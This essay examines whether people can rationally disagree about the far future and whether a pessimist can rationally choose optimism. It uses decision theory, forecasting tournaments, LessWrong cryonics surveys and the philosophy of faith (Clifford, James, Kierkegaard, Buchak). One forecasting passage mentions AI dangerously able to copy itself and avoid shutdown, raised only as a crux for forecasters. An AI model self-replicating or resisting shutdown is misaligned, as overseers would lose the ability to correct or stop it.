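In 1954 Savage set out the theory now known as subjective expected utility. It treats probabilities as facts about a person, revealed by the bets that person would take. For example, someone chooses between winning $100 if future societies mistreat the people they revive and winning $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If they have no preference when 20 of the balls are red, their probability of mistreatment is 20%.

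Another person might be indifferent when only two balls are red, so their probability is 2%. Savage's axioms allow both figures, even though only one is above 9%, the break-even point when a bad future is ten times as bad as a good one is good.

The urn method also works only if the prize is worth the same whatever happens, which is a problem for cryonics because $100 is worth very little to a prisoner under permanent interrogation. People's choices therefore can't fully separate how likely they think a bad revival is from how bad they think it would be. Someone who thinks 5% of revivals are bad, and a bad one is 20 times as bad as a good one is good, values the average revival at −5 units. So does someone who thinks 10% are bad and a bad one is 9.5 times as bad. They will refuse the same contract, and their refusals won't show which of them thinks bad revivals are more likely.

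### Aumann's agreement theorem

According to a famous argument, the 2% buyer and the 20% buyer can't both be rational and keep disagreeing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition. Both people must know the two numbers, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

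A card game shows how this can work. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each has to say how likely the card is to be a 1 or a 4. Suppose the card is the 1.

1. Ann knows the card is low, so she says one half. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same about a high card.
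2. Bob knows the card isn't the 4, so he says one third. If Ann had seen a high card, she would now know it was the 3, and her answer would drop to zero.
3. Ann says one half again. Bob can now work out that the card is low, and he changes his answer to one half.

They now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw. In a passage quoted on Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the general point that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. On this view, someone who hears a well-informed opponent's estimate and doesn't adjust their own at all is ignoring evidence.

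Ann and Bob can do this because each knows exactly what the other could have seen and how the other reasons. Aumann's proof relies on such assumptions without listing them all in the theorem. For instance, the two people must have common knowledge that they share a prior and that each updates it correctly. If even one of these assumptions is weakened in a natural way, people with the same prior can knowingly disagree. People who argue about cryonics usually can't be sure that their opponents are reasoning well, or even reporting their estimates honestly.

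### The case against common priors

The assumption of a shared prior is the most disputed part of the theorem. Defenders of the assumption hold that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, a principle known as the Harsanyi doctrine after the economist John Harsanyi.

Critics reply that no two people have ever been in that position, because a prior is what remains after removing all of a person's evidence, and nobody has held beliefs without evidence. Savage's axioms don't require people to share a prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and notes that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge.

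Hanson has a good answer to people who insist on their own priors. If a pessimist got their outlook from their genes or upbringing, and knows that an optimist did too, it is hard to see why they should trust their own outlook more. They could claim that their upbringing was a better guide to the truth, but they would need evidence for that. This is a strong reason for both to be less sure, though it doesn't establish which prior is right.

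On many subjects, different priors stop mattering as evidence accumulates. Suppose a pessimist starts with a 90% chance of a bad future and an optimist starts with 10%. If both saw evidence that was a thousand times as likely in a good future as in a bad one, their probabilities would fall to about 0.9% and 0.01%, both below the 9% break-even point. Nobody will get evidence that strong about society in 2300 before having to decide on cryonics, so the decision depends largely on the buyer's prior.

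### Whether evidence supports only one answer

Philosophers debate a version of this that doesn't depend on priors. Uniqueness is the view that a given body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence in any claim. On this view, if two people share all their evidence and still differ, at least one has made a mistake. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one answer rational.

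Roger White argues for uniqueness by imagining a pill that gives people a belief at random. If the evidence makes both optimism and pessimism rational, a person could take the pill instead of weighing the evidence and still end up with a rational belief, which seems absurd. Permissivists answer that people have standards for weighing evidence, such as how far to trust a simple theory over a complicated one. A person who reasons from their own standards has grounds to think the result is true, while a pill might give them a belief that their standards reject. White can then ask, as Hanson does about priors, why they trust those standards when other sensible people have different ones.

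Permissivism is most plausible where evidence is thin. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face. Two faces have no star, and nobody knows about the other three. A person asked how confident they are that a star will come up might reasonably answer 1/6, since they know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, they might answer 4/6, since four faces could have one. Two people who answer 1/6 and 4/6 may therefore agree on every fact but be answering slightly different questions.

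Even a permissivist can reject some answers. People can reasonably disagree about a decision when the range of rational answers includes the break-even probability. With a break-even point of 9%, both accepting and declining free preservation are reasonable if the evidence allows any figure from 2% to 20%. If it allows only 1% to 5%, people can still disagree about the figure, but all of them should accept preservation.

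Even if uniqueness is true, people could still reasonably disagree. There might be a single correct probability that nobody can identify, just as there is an exact number of stars in our galaxy that nobody knows. Someone who reasoned carefully and got the probability wrong would be mistaken but hardly foolish.

### Whether to move towards an opponent

The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally good at arithmetic and have been right about equally often. Most people think each friend should become less confident, and perhaps give the two answers equal weight. Others, including the philosopher Thomas Kelly, say that it also matters who did the sum correctly. If the evidence supports $43, the friend who got $43 has better grounds for keeping that answer.

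The friends who disagree about a bill can check their past record and then use a calculator. Two people who disagree about how future societies will treat the revived have no such record, so they can't establish that they are equally reliable. The size of the disagreement matters too. If one friend had said $450, the other would have good reason to suspect a slip. When people disagree about the far future by a factor of 100, each side may likewise suspect the other of a mistake.

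People who decide to compromise can still reasonably disagree about the method. The ordinary average of 2% and 20% is 11%, which is above the 9% break-even point, so a buyer who uses it should decline. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average of the odds, which is the square root of 2 to 98 multiplied by 20 to 80. That gives odds of 1 to 14, or about 6.7%, which is below the break-even point, so a buyer who uses this method should accept.

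People can disagree about whether to buy cryonics because each person decides only for themselves. Launching superintelligence is different because whoever is most optimistic can act for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* is about this problem. Suppose launching would be a mistake, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one of them launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

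*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares such developers to bidders in an auction, where the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Likewise, a developer who alone favours launching should suspect that they have overestimated its value. This gives them a stronger reason to compromise than a cryonics buyer has, and it applies even if all five estimates were reasonable.

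### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) objects that the principle gives unanimous preferences the same authority whether people share their reasons or have conflicting ones, and calls the second case spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident that it will win.

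The problem with this is that both sides can prefer a war that is certain to leave them worse off in total. Suppose the winner gains 10 units, the loser loses 10, and each side loses 1 more by fighting. If both sides think they have an 80% chance of winning, each expects to gain 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 units, but together they will lose 2 units, whoever wins. In the same way, two powerful groups could agree to launch superintelligence because each expects to control it.

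Mongin had earlier proved that if people differ in both their probabilities and their values, a group generally can't respect every unanimous preference and also maximise expected utility, unless it simply follows one of its members. As one remedy, Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Larry Samuelson proposed counting an agreement only if there is a single set of probabilities under which everyone would expect to gain. The war fails this test because no single probability of victory would lead both sides to expect a gain.

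People who disagree about whether the future will be good can still agree on many decisions. An optimist may support preventing pandemics because they could end a wonderful history, while a pessimist may support it because the survivors of a disaster might build a crueller world. Both could be right at once. But they would disagree about whether to settle other planets.

### What the LessWrong surveys found

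LessWrong's annual survey shows that people's choices can match their probability estimates only loosely. In the 2013 survey, the blogger Yvain compared 93 newcomers, with less than six months on the site and no karma (points that readers award for posts), with 134 veterans, who had over two years on the site and more than 1,000 karma. *LessWrong and cryonics* quotes the results.

| | Newcomers | Veterans |
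|---|---|---|
| Average probability that cryonics works | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

The previous year's survey had shown the same pattern, with averages of 15% and 12%. Yvain concluded that the veterans were more sceptical but better at taking ideas seriously, meaning they acted on a small chance of a large benefit when the expected value was good.

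The averages combine veterans who held different views. A reader, Mitchell Porter, noted that veterans who had signed up gave cryonics a 26% chance on average, compared with 12% among those who hadn't. Another reader's breakdown gave a median of 1% for the 32 veterans who didn't want to sign up, 5% for the 44 who were still considering it, and 25% for those who wanted to but hadn't got round to it or couldn't where they lived. So veterans who thought cryonics more likely to work were also keener on it, as expected, and the puzzle arises only from averaging the sceptics and the enthusiasts together.

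*LessWrong and cryonics* also pools 3,920 responses from 2009 to 2014. The correlation between the probability a person gave and their interest in signing up was 0.27, so a simple model based on that probability would account for only about 7% of the variation in interest. Karma had almost no correlation with either (0.06 with interest and −0.04 with probability), and more than a third of the respondents skipped at least one of the three questions. The difference between newcomers and veterans is therefore weak evidence that time on the site changed anyone.

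Other explanations are at least as good. Veterans were probably older and had more money, and many people who disliked the site's enthusiasm for cryonics may have left before they became veterans. Social influence is also likely, because the high rate of signing up is hard to attribute to private calculation. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, which made signing up about 50,000 times as common among respondents as in the world at large.

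The survey also didn't measure whether respondents expected a friendly future. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, respondents were asked for the chance that an average person frozen today will be "successfully restored to life", assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. A respondent who expected revival into slavery could have answered 90% and still sensibly refused to sign up for cryonics.

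### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has run more careful tests of whether arguing moves people closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on various risks or superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years. They exchanged arguments in writing and could earn money for persuading one another.

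The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert ended up estimating a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. Few people changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each risk.

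Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say it would be puzzling for ideal Bayesian reasoners not to change their views as these participants did not. It is less puzzling, they say, if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no one is likely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. That fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later, and the superforecasters didn't change their views either.

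The format may be partly to blame. Former participants complained in the comments of slow replies, hastily written notes and large anonymous teams. A reader put the dropout rate at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The way people gave their answers also mattered, since the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

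The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, did readings and discussed the subject online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

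| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the worried group's estimates was partly due to outside events. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

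The participants also looked for cruxes, events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. For example, a worried participant whose estimate is 25% might give some event a 20% chance, and say their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

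The two groups were much closer on other questions. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. The median worried participant saw a 40% chance. They differed most over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

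Some sceptics also thought the difference hardly mattered for policy, because even a 1% risk was far too high. Agreeing for different reasons is harmless here, but the agreement would end if the policy were so expensive that it was justified at a 20% risk but not at 0.12%.

Arguments about subjects other than AI also show low convergence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies of various disputed questions. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24% that nobody's had, while the rest said it was complicated. Convergence was low even though these scholars could run experiments on the questions.

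### Scoring the forecasts

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. The forecasters had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Over the full set of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

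The institute hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. People who forecast the next three years accurately held the full range of views about 2100.

More recent results count against the forecasters who expected slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved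 one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own to one mistake, doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who made that mistake would have underestimated revenue as well as progress in mathematics and programming, so a dozen bad forecasts may count as little more than one. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

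The results should still change some people's estimates. The sceptics of 2023 gave low estimates for 2100 partly because they thought AI would take centuries to displace humans, and the evidence since then makes 2450 look much too late for that. A sceptic who accepts this and still expects a 30% chance of a very bad outcome in the next thousand years should assign a good part of that 30% to this century.

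The speed of AI progress is weak evidence of whether the future will be good. A person could predict every benchmark result and still not know who will control the technology or how they will treat people with nothing to offer. The tournaments didn't test this either. The 2023 study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent collapse of the population or economy, which excludes a rich dictatorship that torments ten billion people forever.

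Waiting for the outcome won't settle much, even on the questions the forecasters did answer. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, someone who gave it a 0.12% chance will have done only slightly better than someone who gave it 20%. The first thought survival 99.88% likely and the second 80%, so the result would favour the first by about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the second by about 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

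## Whether optimism is a leap of faith for a pessimist

A pessimist who can't expect much evidence before having to decide may still want to be an optimist. Whether that takes a leap of faith depends on what optimism means, because people use the word for at least four things:

- believing that a good future is likely
- hoping for a good future
- acting on a small chance of a good future
- treating a good future as certain

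A pessimist who thinks that only 10% of revivals would lead to a good future can't also believe that a good future is likely, or treat it as certain, without changing their mind or contradicting themselves. They can still hope for a good future, or act on the possibility of one, because neither requires a high probability.

### Hoping, acting and being certain

On the usual philosophical account, people hope for something if they want it and think it possible but not certain. The philosopher Adrienne Martin imagines a man and a woman with cancer who join the same drug trial, knowing that it has less than a 1% chance of curing them. He joins mainly to help future patients, while she says that the chance of a cure keeps her going. Both want to live and they agree about the odds, but she hopes in a way that he doesn't, without misjudging the evidence. A pessimist can hope for a good revival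 in the same way.

Hope can still affect how people read evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Søren Kierkegaard* describes his view that hope or despair can help or hinder people when they interpret ambiguous evidence about one another. A hopeful reader of modern history may dwell on the abolition of slavery, and a despairing one on factory farms. A pessimist who wants to hope without fooling themselves has to consider both.

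Whether it makes sense to act on a small chance of a good future depends on the stakes. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units and a bad one, which is only dull, is worth −5. With a 10% chance of a good future, the average revival is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5, or 5.5 units, so the pessimist should accept preservation if it is cheap enough. At the same odds, if a bad future is more than a ninth as bad as a good one is good, even free preservation isn't worthwhile. A pessimist can buy cryonics without being inconsistent if the bad future they expect is a disappointment rather than torture.

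Treating a good future as certain leads to absurd choices. Lara Buchak (2012) points out in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* that someone who acted as if God's existence were certain should take a bet that wins a penny if God exists and loses $1 million otherwise. Likewise, a cryonics buyer who treated a good future as certain should accept a penny to delete every contract clause that protects them from a bad one. Another problem is that, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a probability of 100%.

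### How much evidence would be enough

The pessimist could come to believe in a good future by finding evidence for it. Bayes' rule applies here as it does for revival. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the evidence's probability in good futures divided by its probability in bad ones. A pessimist who gives a good future a 10% chance starts at odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 9 brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, and a ratio of 81 brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%. The table gives the ratio needed from other starting points.

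| Starting chance of a good future | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 |

A ratio of nine is hard to reach. Even if every good future would produce the evidence, no more than one bad future in nine could do so. Past moral progress gives a much lower ratio. Suppose that 95% of worlds heading for a good future would have abolished legal slavery by now, and 60% of worlds heading for a bad one would have too. The ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a 10% probability of a good future to only 15%. News that scientists have preserved another organ has a ratio close to one, because a cruel society could use the technique as easily as a kind one.

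Better evidence would show how people treat those who can't reward or punish them. For example, over the next fifty years most countries might end factory farming and give enforceable rights to beings who can't vote or protest. If this would happen in half of the worlds heading for a good future but only one in twenty of the others, seeing it would raise the pessimist's probability of a good future from 10% to about 53%. The treatment of the first revived people would be even better evidence, but it would come too late for anyone who had to sign up before then.

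Several weaker pieces of evidence can together be strong: if four independent pieces are each three times as likely in good futures as in bad ones, all four together are 81 times as likely. But falling violence, rising wealth and wider education may all result from the same few causes, in which case multiplying their ratios would count much of the evidence more than once.

The pessimist's 10% is a chance given revival, so it should already allow for the evidence that revival itself would provide.

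### Defending a pessimistic prior

A 10% prior on a good future is as strong a claim as a 90% one, because someone who started at even odds would need equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of nine, to reach either. Even if the same evidence permits more than one answer, as permissivists hold, a pessimist should be able to explain why 10% is one of them.

A bad revival requires many things to happen. Society has to survive and learn to repair the dead, someone has to want to revive this person, and then someone has to treat them badly or neglect them. Pessimists sometimes argue that a good future needs many things to go right, whereas a single failure is enough for a bad one. That is a fair reason to doubt that civilisation will last, but it overlooks the requirements for a bad revival. The number of requirements for either outcome also depends largely on how finely a person divides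 them.

A buyer can be cautious without assuming a bad future, though caution is another common defence of that assumption. Drug regulators treat a new drug as unsafe until its maker shows otherwise, but they don't have to believe that it is harmful. They only need to think that the harm would be bad enough to justify waiting for proof. Cryonics buyers can likewise insist on a high chance of a good future before accepting, without lowering their estimate of that chance.

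A pessimist can usefully ask where the 10% came from. If it came mostly from imagining nuclear war and collapse, it has little bearing on societies that can revive the dead. Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 30% after noticing this would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21, instead of 81, to reach 90%.

### Optimism bias and gloom about the world

Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, which they call optimism bias. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than others to own a home and less likely to develop a drinking problem. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate their risk of various misfortunes, told them the average risk, and asked them again. The volunteers changed their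 estimates more when the news was better than they had expected than when it was worse.

The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that surveys like Weinstein's can find a bias where none exists. Suppose that five people in a hundred will get a disease, and everyone knows who. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), 95 people answer −3 and five answer +3, all correctly. The average, −2.7, looks like extreme optimism. Hahn, Harris and others later found that unbiased simulated reasoners could reproduce the lopsided updating in Sharot's experiment, and that real people updated in a lopsided way even about neutral events. Sharot and a colleague replied that the bias remains after proper controls. The dispute is about how strong the bias is and whether these methods can measure it. Most of the experiments also concern events with known rates, which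 the distant future doesn't have.

People are also often hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about the world. For most of the past two decades, about 80% or more of Americans have told Gallup that they are satisfied with their own lives, while fewer than half have been satisfied with how things are going in the country. A likely reason is that people know their own lives firsthand but learn about the rest of the country from the news, which reports disasters more than ordinary days.

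A forecast about revival is partly about the buyer's own life and partly about society, so either tendency could affect it. Respondents to Hanson's polls worried least about the quality of life after revival. Optimism bias could explain this, but so could a sensible belief that cruel societies rarely revive anyone. The research gives both optimists and pessimists a reason to check their estimates, but it doesn't show how much to change them.

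### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known argument against choosing to be an optimist comes from the English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner doubts that his old ship is safe, but repairs would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the emigrants on board, until he sincerely believes the ship is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to the belief. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

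Some optimists about the future reason like Clifford's shipowner, who suppressed his doubts about his ship by recalling its earlier voyages. They point out that humanity has survived every previous danger. A cryonics buyer who suppresses doubts in this way risks mainly their own life, which seems less serious, although Clifford denied that any belief is private. He thought that people who believe things because they are comforting become credulous and make it easier for others to deceive them. The comparison fits better when someone sells preservation contracts or launches a superintelligence, because other people then bear the risk, as the ship's passengers did.

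Clifford's rule applies equally to pessimists. Someone who feels sure that the future will be terrible, after reading a few vivid stories and avoiding anyone who disagrees, has also formed a belief without enough evidence. The rule is harder to apply to someone who assigns a probability instead of holding a firm belief. When there is little evidence, a 10% estimate or a wide range may be an honest response to it.

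Clifford also says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't yet justify belief, because acting and watching the results produces the evidence they lack. A pessimist can therefore buy cryonics on a small chance without breaking Clifford's rule. But his reason hardly applies to the buyer, who will learn how future people behave only after it is too late to decline. It applies better to people who run preservation organisations, who can watch what happens to the people in their care and improve their methods.

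### Kierkegaard's leap

The phrase "leap of faith" is usually associated with Søren Kierkegaard, but according to Logos' *Kierkegaard's Leap of Faith*, he never used it in his published writings. He did write about a leap, most fully in *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), which he published under the pseudonym Johannes Climacus. Climacus describes faith as holding on to something objectively uncertain with the greatest possible passion. He writes, "Without risk, no faith," and compares the believer to someone out over 70,000 fathoms of water. By this standard, a person who treats a good future as certain has no faith in it, because they see no risk.

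Readers disagree about how far this view rejects reason. Climacus calls the Christian claim that God became a man a contradiction, and some critics conclude that he wants people to believe something logically impossible. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Danish word for "contradiction" could also mean a tension or incongruity, and Kierkegaard thought reason could justify neither accepting nor rejecting the claim.

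Climacus was asking how a person should relate to a promise of eternal happiness. Historical research can only make Christianity more or less probable, and he thought that no probability could support a total commitment. Buying cryonics requires no such commitment, and a probability is what the buyer needs to decide. Climacus also held that a person with the right passion could be "in truth" even if their belief was false. But a passionate belief that the revivers will be kind would not help someone who woke up in captivity. In his account of Christianity, faith also needs more than an effort of will, because God has to make it possible. People who expect a good future have no equivalent source of faith.

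One of his points does apply to cryonics. A person can always think longer about a decision, so at some stage they have to want to stop. Someone who keeps reading forecasts until they die will have declined cryonics without choosing to. Signing the contract takes an act of will in this sense, but so does deciding to be buried, and neither requires a person to raise their estimate of the chance of a good future.

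### James's conditions

William James, in *The Will to Believe*, argued against Clifford that people may sometimes let their hopes and fears decide what they believe. He allowed this only when evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both answers are real possibilities to the person, and forced if the person can't avoid choosing. It is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. According to Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, James doesn't really disagree with Clifford about cases like the shipowner's, in which an inspection could have settled the question.

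The conditions give different answers for buying cryonics and for believing that the future will be good.

| Condition | Buying cryonics | Believing in a good future |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes, for anyone seriously considering it | Yes, for some pessimists |
| Forced | Yes, because a person who never decides has declined | No, because a person can stay at 10% |
| Momentous | Yes for the dying, less so for the healthy, who can cancel later | Only if the belief changes what happens |
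| Undecidable by evidence | Only if the evidence allows answers on both sides of the break-even probability | Partly, because evidence still favours some estimates over others |

James would object to the answer that belief isn't forced. He argued that leaving a question open is also a decision made by the passions, and carries the same risk of missing the truth. He thought a person who waits for proof in religion may lose the benefit of faith. But a cryonics customer can buy the contract while doubting that the future will be good, and the doubt won't make revival less likely. Someone who stays at 10% therefore loses nothing, unless the evidence better supports a higher estimate.

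So James's permission is little help to a pessimist who wants to believe. It applies much better to the decision to buy, especially for a dying person whose evidence allows probability estimates both above and below the break-even point. That person must choose, can't choose again, and may reasonably decide by temperament. Since James counted fear among the passions, his argument also permits a frightened person to decline.

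James also admitted that people can't believe things just by deciding to. Nobody can will themselves to think that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. He thought the will has more influence over which ideas a person finds credible, through habit, company and hopes. A pessimist could therefore become an optimist by spending years among optimists, even if the optimists were wrong.

### Buchak's account of faith

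For Buchak, a person has faith in a claim if they take a risk on it and would rather commit now than look at more evidence first. This doesn't require any particular degree of belief. In her example, Ann and Erin both think there is a 90% chance that Dan will keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret, while Erin asks a third person about him before telling him hers. Only Ann has acted on faith, although they hold the same belief and take the same risk.

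By this definition, many cautious cryonics customers lack faith in the future. Customers who leave instructions not to revive them into a cruel society want somebody to check what it is like first, just as the husband in another of her examples hires a detective to watch his wife. They are acting on the chance of a good future while trying to reduce the danger of a bad one, which seems wiser than faith if anyone will be there to follow the instructions.

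On Buchak's account, faith is rational only if the person thinks the claim is likely enough to justify the risk, and committing now is at least as good as waiting for evidence. The claim can be improbable and still meet the first condition. In her main example, the risky act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while the safe act is worth 1 either way, so any probability above 10% is enough. But if a good future is worth 100 and a bad one −1,000, the expected value of revival is −890 for a pessimist who gives the good future a 10% chance. Faith can't make that a good bet, and Buchak doesn't suggest that it could. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), on Why Evolution Is True, she says people shouldn't "manufacture high credences when the evidence doesn't yield them" (a credence is a degree of belief).

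The condition about waiting is harder to meet than it looks. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would change the decision for the better. Suppose a buyer thinks that 95 of every 100 revivals are good, worth 100 units each, and five are bad, worth −1,000 each. Without more evidence, the average revival is worth 45 units. Suppose also that an imperfect forecast would give a warning before 80% of bad revivals and 20% of good ones, which means four bad revivals and 19 good ones. Although most of these warnings are false, a buyer who declines after every warning gives up 1,900 units and avoids a loss of 4,000, which raises the average across all 100 to 66.

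If the bad future were only as bad as the good one is good, the same buyer would accept even after a warning, so ignoring the forecast would not leave the buyer worse off. Faith is therefore easiest to justify when the worst outcome is fairly mild, and hardest when the buyer is one of the people who most fear being revived.

Delay can change this, because a buyer who waits for the forecast might die before signing up and lose the chance of preservation. If the risk of that is above about 32%, they should commit at once. A patient with weeks to live may well face a risk that high. A healthy 30-year-old has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next year, so waiting adds little risk, except that illness could make life insurance expensive. Someone who has already signed up can keep looking at evidence and cancel if it is bad enough. That is usually better than faith in Buchak's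 sense, because it protects the buyer if they die early and still lets them change their mind.

She also points out that faith is safer when a belief already rests on a lot of evidence, since one more piece is less likely to overturn it. Beliefs about how future societies will treat the revived rest on very little evidence. Under her theory of risk, a cautious person who strongly believes something may refuse free evidence for fear that it will mislead them. But the same caution means a buyer needs more confidence before accepting a dangerous gamble, so it won't help a pessimist.

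Faith may be more useful to the people who look after preserved patients. In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, Buchak (2017) argues that faith helps people carry out long and risky projects that they might otherwise abandon. A storage organisation whose staff reconsidered the project after every gloomy forecast would probably not last for a century. But the organisation would still need a point at which to stop, or it might keep its patients for a society that meant to harm them.

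### Beliefs that help make themselves true

James thought his case was strongest "where faith in a fact can help create the fact." Someone who trusts that a new acquaintance likes them will behave warmly, and so may make a friend. He also describes a few robbers who can loot a train because each passenger expects that anyone who resists will be shot before the others help. If the passengers all believed that the others would join them, they would all resist, and nobody would attempt the robbery.

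One person's optimism can do almost nothing to make a good distant future more likely. Suppose that a good future has a 10% chance if everybody is pessimistic and a 30% chance if everybody is optimistic, with each of eight billion people contributing equally. One pessimist who becomes an optimist then raises the chance by one in 40 billion. A buyer who became an optimist for that reason would be changing their estimate enormously for almost no improvement in the odds. People who write the laws on preservation or control powerful AI have far more influence, but it comes from their actions, most of which they can take without expecting to succeed.

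Optimism might affect the future if many people share it. Voters who think a decent future is possible may be more willing to pay for it, and countries that expect others to keep an agreement are more likely to keep it themselves. Perry thought most of the social conditions for cryonics to succeed depended on how many people supported it. But optimism can also do harm, as it did to the shipowner's passengers. People who are sure things will turn out well have less reason to prepare for disasters or protect the powerless, and some of those who work hardest to prevent catastrophes do so because they think one is likely.

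Even a belief that helps make itself true can be too optimistic. In the example with eight billion people, universal confidence raises the chance of a good future only to 30%, so anyone who was sure of one would be badly wrong. If the chance rises steadily with people's average confidence, the only estimate that would be accurate if everyone held it is 12.5%, only slightly above the pessimist's starting estimate. Belief has a much stronger effect in the train example, where the passengers would be right to expect successful resistance if they all expected it, and right to expect a robbery if they didn't. If the future worked like that, a whole society could choose optimism and be right, but each person would still need evidence that the others were choosing it.
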